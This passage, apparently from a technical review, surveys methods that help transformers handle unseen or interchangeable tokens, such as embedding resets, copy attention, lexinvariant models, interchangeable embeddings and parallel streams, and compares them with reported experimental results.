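T5-base scored 96 per cent on lexical items with real words, 74 to 80 per cent with invented strings that do not occur in its pretraining text, and 37 per cent with new tokens that started from random vectors. In familiar roles, its accuracy was 97, 70 to 78 and 79 per cent respectively. The model had to write the replaced words in every case.

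## Training a model to keep the rule and still remember words

A model seems to lose its general rule because training fills the embeddings with information and the later layers adapt to it. One remedy is to keep erasing the embeddings. Yihong Chen and colleagues introduced this method in *Improving language plasticity via pretraining with active forgetting* (2023), to make it easier to add new languages to an existing model. Active forgetting works as follows:

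1. Train the model normally for k steps.
2. Replace every embedding with a new random vector and leave the other weights alone.
3. Repeat until the end of training.

Each reset erases what a word's vector holds about its class, so the layers can't rely on the vector for that information. The layers are also repeatedly trained on vectors that are close to random, so a random vector at test time resembles the training inputs.

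Anand and colleagues tried resets every 100, 1,000 and 5,000 steps on the grammar task and chose 1,000. Accuracy on random vectors, which falls to zero in ordinary training, became nearly perfect at every skew they tested, even though the model also had to output the new tokens. Learning took longer when the word frequencies were more skewed. At a skew of 1.5, the model needed almost 60,000 steps before it relied more on context than on memory for common words, and its accuracy dropped much further after each reset.

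Resetting the embeddings also keeps the model from remembering words. A linear probe on the embeddings never separated nouns from adjectives better than chance. In the label task, with resets every 500 steps, the network lost all in-weights learning and could not name an item's label unless the prompt gave it. A language model trained this way would have trouble with any question that the prompt doesn't answer, because it could not tell from a word's vector which word it was reading.

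### Stopping the resets

Anand and colleagues therefore tried temporary forgetting, which resets the embeddings every k steps for the first N steps and then lets them train normally. In the label task, k was 1,000 and N was 8,000, so the network went through only about eight resets. At the end of training, it could still read labels for random vectors, and it used memory for common tokens about 90 per cent as much as a network trained normally.

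In the grammar task, N controls the balance between keeping the rule and remembering words. A very large N gives much the same result as permanent resetting, while a small one preserves the rule only some of the time. With the k and N found by searching many combinations, the models used memory for common words and context for rare ones at every skew from 1 upwards, and they were nearly perfect on random vectors. Their accuracy on the rarest tenths of the vocabulary also recovered, even at a skew of 1.5.

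The rule survives after the resets stop, possibly because rare words keep training the layers on nearly random vectors. After temporary forgetting, the embeddings of common nouns and adjectives form separate groups, but those of rare words show no such structure and stay close to the initial random distribution. If this explanation is right, the method depends on a vocabulary with many rare words, and the rule might still fade if training went on long enough to move their vectors too.

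Stronger weight decay would be a simpler remedy, but it barely helped with rare words. Even the stronger setting that Anand and colleagues used, 0.1, would shorten an otherwise unchanged embedding by only about a quarter over 60,000 steps, and a shorter embedding can still mark a word as a noun. This estimate assumes that the software multiplies the decay by their learning rate.

### Repairing a finished model

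Resetting the embeddings of a finished model would destroy much of what it knows. For such models, Anand and colleagues devised probabilistic temporary forgetting, a form of fine-tuning:

1. Take a batch of ordinary text and give each token a 10 per cent chance of having its embedding replaced by a random vector.
2. Let the model predict the text, and update its weights.
3. Put the original embedding table back, and continue with the next batch.

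They trained GPT-2 large this way for 2,000 steps on sentences from Wikipedia, then tested it on the syllogism about X, Y and Z. Accuracy rose from 2 to 92.7 per cent when X was an unseen token, and fell slightly, from 93.3 to 92.3 per cent, when all three terms were letters. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same text left accuracy on the unseen token well below chance.

Wikipedia contains few syllogisms, so the fine-tuning probably did not teach the model a new rule of logic. More likely, GPT-2 already had a procedure for the syllogism, and the random vectors trained its layers to handle an unfamiliar X. This is an easy case, because only one term is new and the answer is always a familiar letter. The syllogism with letters also tests little of what the model still remembers. Restoring the embedding table protects the embeddings, but fine-tuning also changed the other weights.

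Probabilistic temporary forgetting doesn't make a model better at using context in general. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding*, fine-tuned GPT-2 on 5,000 short arithmetic problems and tested it on problems with letters in place of numbers. A prompt might state that L + Y = E, then ask how many pages someone has read after reading L yesterday and Y today. Models often answered with the result of a different sum in the prompt. The method did worse here than ordinary fine-tuning, and so did L2 regularisation. The letters are familiar tokens, so practice with random vectors, which prepares a model for unfamiliar tokens, doesn't address the difficulty in this task.

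### Logic problems and copy attention

Temporary forgetting worked less well in *To See the Unseen*, where a ten-layer network had to write out its reasoning about unseen symbols. Lazić and colleagues reset the embeddings every 100 or 1,000 steps during 50,000-step runs. The standard network could handle unseen symbols when the resets continued to the end, if it had trained on enough different symbols, but its accuracy on unseen symbols collapsed when the resets stopped after 10,000 steps.

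At least two differences between the experiments could explain this. First, the logic problems use all their symbols equally often, so no large group of rare symbols keeps its nearly random vectors after the last reset. Second, Anand and colleagues test with freshly drawn vectors, whereas the unseen symbols in the logic task are in the embedding table throughout, and training pushes their output scores down as soon as the resets stop. Testing the logic network with freshly drawn vectors would help separate these explanations.

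Lazić and colleagues got better results with copy attention, the direct route from input to output mentioned earlier. It works like ordinary attention but adds up the input embeddings themselves instead of computed values. Apart from a constant factor, its output at position i is

zᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼeⱼ

where eⱼ is the embedding of the token at position j and aᵢⱼ is the attention weight, which the network learns to compute. The network adds zᵢ to its final vector yᵢ before scoring the vocabulary, so the score of token t becomes

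sₜ = norm(yᵢ + zᵢ) · eₜ

where norm rescales the vector to a standard length. The same eₜ appears in both formulas because the tables are tied. Suppose the embeddings have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. If copy attention puts all its weight on a position that holds token t, then, before rescaling, it adds 1 to the score of t and nothing to the scores of other tokens. This works for any vector, including one the network has never seen.

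Copying also depends on the number of different symbols in the training data. With copy attention and ordinary embeddings, networks trained on 600, 2,400 or 9,600 symbols all learned to handle an unseen query early in training, but only the network trained on 9,600 kept this ability. The table summarises the results for each treatment of the embeddings.

| Embeddings | Standard network | With copy attention |
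|---|---|---|
| Trained normally | Fails on unseen symbols | Handles an unseen query if training used enough symbols; fails if all symbols are unseen |
| Reset throughout training | Works if training used enough symbols | Works |
| Reset for the first 10,000 steps | Fails once the resets stop | Works, except with 150 training symbols |
| Frozen at their random starting values | Works, but less accurately or only with more training symbols | Works |

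Freezing the embeddings needs no schedule of resets, but it made predictions considerably worse when Lazić and colleagues trained networks with 4 to 16 layers on C4, a large collection of web text. A frozen vector still identifies its word, so the other weights can store facts about it, but related words no longer get related vectors, and the layers have to make up for this. Copy attention, by contrast, improved predictions slightly.

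Freezing or resetting only the vectors of the logical symbols, while letting words such as "if" and "then" train normally, worked worse than treating all the embeddings the same way. Treating only the symbols would seem to be enough, and the result remains unexplained.

### Why new symbols are easier to read than to write

Boix-Adserà and colleagues offer a theory of both the diversity effect and the trouble with copying. They describe a task using templates, which are strings containing placeholders for symbols. For example, the template αα is labelled +1 and αβ is labelled −1, where α and β stand for any two different symbols. A network trained on AA, BB and AB should also label CC and CD correctly.

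Their theorem about reading new symbols shows how much the variety of the training data matters. With a probability close to 1 − δ, a transformer's error on any string that fits a template is at most

C√(log(1/δ)/n) + C√(1/ρ)

where n is the number of training examples, C is a constant that depends on the task, and ρ measures diversity. To find ρ, take the symbol that is most likely to appear in the open places of any one template, and divide 1 by its probability. If training draws the two symbols of αβ evenly from m symbols, each symbol appears in a share 2/m of the strings, so ρ is m/2. Going from 150 to 9,600 symbols multiplies ρ by 64 and makes the second term eight times smaller. More examples with the same 150 symbols reduce only the first term.

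The proof treats the network as a classifier that labels a new string by its similarity to the training strings. In a transformer, this similarity depends on which positions hold the same symbol. CC therefore relates to most of the training strings as AA does, and receives the same label. A fully connected network, which has no attention, compares strings position by position. Neither CC nor CD shares a symbol with any training string, so the network can't tell them apart, and Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that no amount of training data changes this.

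This theorem assumes that only the last layer learns, so it describes a transformer with frozen embeddings, in which no learned region can form. This fits the good results with frozen embeddings in the logic task, but the theorem doesn't imply that an ordinary model will keep the rule while its embeddings change.

Writing a new symbol is harder, and one can estimate by how much. When a network has to repeat the token x, an attention layer scores each token t by eₓᵀAeₜ, where A is a matrix of learned weights. Early in training, n different training symbols change A by roughly

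ΔA = η Σᵢ eᵢeᵢᵀ

with a small step size η. If the embeddings are random vectors of length 1 with d entries, the square of the dot product between two of them averages 1/d. The score for correctly copying a trained symbol then rises by about η(1 + (n − 1)/d), and that for an unseen symbol by ηn/d. The unseen symbol thus makes n/(n + d − 1) times as much progress. As d grows, this goes to zero, in line with the theorem on copying mentioned earlier.

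The same estimate may explain why training on more symbols helps. The logic network's embeddings have 1,024 entries, so progress for an unseen symbol would be 13 per cent of that for a trained one when there are 150 training symbols, and 90 per cent when there are 9,600. The estimate holds only at the start of training. Later, training lowers the scores of tokens that never occur, which may be why the standard logic network failed even with 9,600 symbols.

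Boix-Adserà and colleagues solve the copying problem by adding one number, b, to each attention head. They replace A with A + bI, where I is the identity matrix. This adds b times eₓ · eₜ to the score, a term that equals b when t is the token to copy and is close to zero otherwise. Every training example that rewards copying raises b, which helps the model copy unseen symbols as much as trained ones. Copy attention is based on this idea but uses separate heads, so that a network can copy from one place while it computes something else.

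A second number, a, makes it easier for a head to match two occurrences of the same symbol, whatever vector represents it. On several template tasks, such changes cut the amount of training data needed by about a factor of ten. Adding 288 such numbers to GPT-2's 117 million parameters also improved its predictions on ordinary text, lowering its perplexity from 64.00 to 60.46 on a small collection of Wikipedia text and from 16.83 to 16.40 on a larger one. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

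### New vectors for every text

Resets still leave the embeddings some time to learn. Huang, Zelikman and colleagues (2023), in *Lexinvariant Language Models*, removed even that. Their model has no embedding table. It draws a new random vector for each token at the start of every text and uses it wherever the token appears in that text, for both input and output. Averaged over the random vectors, such a model gives a text the same probability if one consistently exchanges its symbols:

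p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(π(x₁), …, π(xₙ))

for every one-to-one exchange π. If the symbols are letters, "a big banana" and "e cop cekeke" are equally probable.

The model can still learn English, because its other weights store how English letters follow one another. It has to infer from the text which symbol stands for which letter, as in solving a cipher. Huang and colleagues trained a probe to read this mapping from the model's internal vectors, and near the end of a 512-character text the probe identified the letters with 99.6 per cent precision.

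They trained versions with 150 million parameters on the Pile, a collection of text and code. With single characters as tokens, the model's perplexity fell to 3.38 after 511 characters, compared with 2.00 for a standard model. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the gap closed much more slowly. In theory, the length of text needed to reach a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the vocabulary, and this vocabulary is 250 times as large as the 128-character one. A 512-token text repeats only a few of its words, so the model has little information about the rest.

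In return, the model is far better at tasks that depend only on the prompt. In one task, it had to look up a symbol in a list of pairs. With the larger vocabulary, it was right 92.1 per cent of the time, compared with 21.5 per cent for the standard model. Huang and colleagues report that it was about four times as accurate as the standard model on average across two such tasks, three collections of text and both vocabularies.

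They consider the full method too extreme for practical use, since a prompt would have to establish the meaning of every word in it. A milder version gives random vectors to about 20 per cent of the tokens in each text and learned ones to the rest. On BIG-bench, a broad set of tasks, this version was 25 per cent more likely to improve on a standard model than to do worse. Probabilistic temporary forgetting applies much the same idea to a model that is already trained.

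### Random vectors for chosen symbols

In logic or programming, one often knows which symbols are interchangeable, so a model can treat those specially and learn everything else as usual. Işık, Cinbis and Aydin Gol (2024), in *Interchangeable Token Embeddings for Extendable Vocabulary and Alpha-Equivalence*, build the vector of each interchangeable symbol from two parts. The first part is learned and shared by all of these symbols, and marks them as, say, variables. The second is random and distinguishes one variable from another. Because the random parts are redrawn at every training step, the model can't attach information to a particular symbol. Ordinary tokens have their own learned vectors, with zeros in place of the random part.

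They tested this on linear temporal logic, which engineers use to state how a system should behave over time, for instance that a condition must hold at every step. The model receives a formula and must produce a sequence of events that satisfies it. The training formulas contained up to 5 propositions (the variables of this logic), and the test formulas contained up to 10. The model solved 90.8 per cent of the test formulas, and 77.7 per cent in a similar test with ordinary propositional logic. On both tests, it did better than a model that had learned embeddings for all 10 propositions and was trained with their names shuffled.

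The two parts have to be scaled to the same length. Without this step, the scores fell to 29.5 and 14.1 per cent. The random part can have very few entries. In the temporal logic test it had five, each 1 or −1, which allows 32 different symbols.

On formulas with at most 5 propositions, the model trained with this method solved 95.9 per cent, slightly fewer than the model with shuffled names (98.0 per cent) and a standard one (98.2 per cent). However, the standard model's accuracy depends heavily on how the propositions are named in its training data. When Işık and colleagues renamed them so that they always first appeared in the same order in the answer, it solved only 34.1 per cent of the normal test formulas. The models that solved 95.9 and 98.0 per cent were trained on this renamed data.

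To measure how much a model depends on names, they rename the symbols in a problem in many ways, collect the answers and undo the renaming. If P is the number of versions and U the number of different answers that remain, the score is

1 − (U − 1)/(P − 1)

Scores range from 0 for a model that never repeats an answer to 1 for a model that always gives the same answer. The new model scored 0.98 on formulas of the familiar kind with 5 propositions. It scored 0.28 on the harder test set, with 10 propositions, so its answers still depended on which random vectors it drew.

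A model can answer correctly and still score low for consistency, because many formulas have several solutions. In a later experiment, GPT-5.2 solved 99.7 per cent of a set of propositional formulas but scored only 0.01 for consistency on those with 5 propositions. Testers should therefore read consistency together with accuracy.

### One stream for each symbol

Random vectors make a model insensitive to names only on average. In January 2026, Işık and Li (2026), in *Names Don't Matter*, presented a transformer whose answers provably do not depend on names at all. It processes a text in several parallel streams, one for each interchangeable symbol:

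1. In the stream for symbol a, every a receives a vector meaning "this one", and every other interchangeable symbol receives a vector meaning "another one". Ordinary tokens keep their usual vectors.
2. All streams pass through layers with the same weights.
3. The streams exchange information through their average. At each position that holds an interchangeable symbol, the model uses the vector from that symbol's own stream instead of the average.
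4. At the end, the model averages the scores for ordinary tokens over all streams and takes the score for each interchangeable symbol from its own stream.

Renaming the symbols only changes the order of the streams. The streams share their weights and the model averages across them, so it gives the same answer under the new names. A new symbol also doesn't need a new vector, which could lie outside the learned region, because it is represented as "this one" in its own stream and "another one" in the others.

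Exact invariance also improved accuracy. The table compares the two methods on formulas with at most 5 propositions, after training on the renamed data or on a tenth of the normal data.

| Task and training data | Random vectors | Parallel streams |
|---|---|---|
| Propositional logic, renamed | 93.3% | 98.0% |
| Propositional logic, one tenth | 55.2% | 70.4% |
| Temporal logic, renamed | 95.9% | 98.2% |
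| Temporal logic, one tenth | 87.3% | 93.5% |

On the harder set with up to 10 propositions, the new model solved 95.1 per cent of the propositional formulas, compared with the 77.7 per cent reported for random vectors. In temporal logic, the methods performed similarly. Işık and Li think the main difficulty there is reasoning about time, which renaming does not affect.

The streams take time and memory. With S symbols and a text of L tokens, the attention computation grows as S · L² instead of L². Ten symbols raised the average time per problem from 3.4 to 5.1 milliseconds, which was manageable, but a long program may have hundreds of variables, which would make the computation impractical. The model also can't write an interchangeable symbol that is absent from the input, because such a symbol has no stream. It therefore can't do tasks such as writing code that needs new variable names.

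Işık and Li can also convert an existing transformer. They reuse its vectors for two symbols, one to mean "this one" and the other to mean "another one", leave out the exchange between streams, and then fine-tune the model. After one pass through the training data, a converted temporal logic model solved 85.9 per cent of the harder set, which the original could not process. On formulas with at most 5 propositions, its accuracy fell from 98.0 to 94.8 per cent. In propositional logic the fall was larger, from 95.6 to 87.5 per cent. These were small models trained only on logic, so it is unclear how well the conversion would work for a general language model.

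### Separating context from memory

Chen, Wang and colleagues published another approach in March 2026. They trained ordinary transformers on labelled handwritten characters and examined the final vector for the queried character. These vectors formed a separate group for each character in networks that relied on memory, while in networks that relied on context they shifted with the label in the prompt. Networks rarely did both well, and the researchers suspect that the two kinds of information compete for the same space.

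The CoQE design encodes the query and the examples in the prompt separately. One part of the network encodes the query as a vector φ, and another encodes the examples as a vector ω. The answer depends on the dot product ω · φ. For labels, the network stores one ω per label as its memory. If a label appears in the prompt, a vector computed from the prompt replaces the stored one.

Without added noise, this network also came to rely on memory, scoring 55 per cent on the context test, where guessing gives 50, and 99.6 per cent on the memory test. Chen and colleagues therefore added noise to its output scores during training. At the level they chose, it scored 91.2 per cent on context and 89.3 per cent on memory. With less noise, the scores were 81.9 and 95.3 per cent. Some conflict between the two abilities remains, but it is milder than in an ordinary transformer.

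They repeated the experiment using embeddings from Llama models instead of images. With embeddings from the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, an ordinary transformer scored 50 per cent on context and 99.1 per cent on memory, while CoQE scored 80.1 and 97.3 per cent. But the items in the context test have vectors that resemble those in training, so these results don't show whether CoQE would handle a random vector. CoQE also requires a prompt that divides cleanly into examples and a query, and its theory covers only single-value answers.

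### Choosing a method

The table compares what the methods keep, what they give up and how large the tested models were.

| Method | Keeps | Gives up or lacks | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active forgetting | A rule for new vectors | Memory in the embeddings | Networks with 4 to 10 layers |
| Temporary forgetting | The rule, and memory for common words | Needs copy attention in the logic task | Networks with 4 to 10 layers |
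| Probabilistic temporary forgetting | The original embeddings, and the syllogism for a new X | No evidence yet on writing new tokens | GPT-2 large (774 million parameters) |
| Frozen embeddings | A rule for new vectors | Much accuracy on ordinary text | Networks with 4 to 16 layers |
| Copy attention | Trainable embeddings | Needs resets or freezing when all symbols are new | Networks with 4 to 16 layers |
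| Lexinvariant model | A rule for every token | Fixed word meanings | 150 million parameters |
| Interchangeable embeddings | A rule for chosen symbols, and memory for other tokens | Some accuracy on familiar problems; needs training from scratch | Small logic models, up to 10 propositions |
| Parallel streams | Exact invariance for chosen symbols, and memory for other tokens | Speed with many symbols; new symbols in the output | Small logic models, up to 10 propositions |
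| CoQE | Most of both memory and use of context | No test on random vectors | Small networks and GPT-2 |

The last column matters less for formulas, because a user may need only a small specialised model, and one can list the interchangeable symbols in advance. Parallel streams are then the strongest choice if there are few symbols. Ordinary text has no such list. Even in a program, Işık and colleagues point out, names such as "electricity bill" and "water bill" may be interchangeable to the computer but still tell a reader something useful.

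A developer who wants to add tokens to a general language model can therefore use either resets during pretraining or random vectors during fine-tuning. The second option requires much less compute, since it took 2,000 steps on GPT-2 large and left the embedding table unchanged. If the model also has to write the new tokens, adding copy attention may help, based on the results on logic problems, but no one has yet tried that combination on a pretrained language model.
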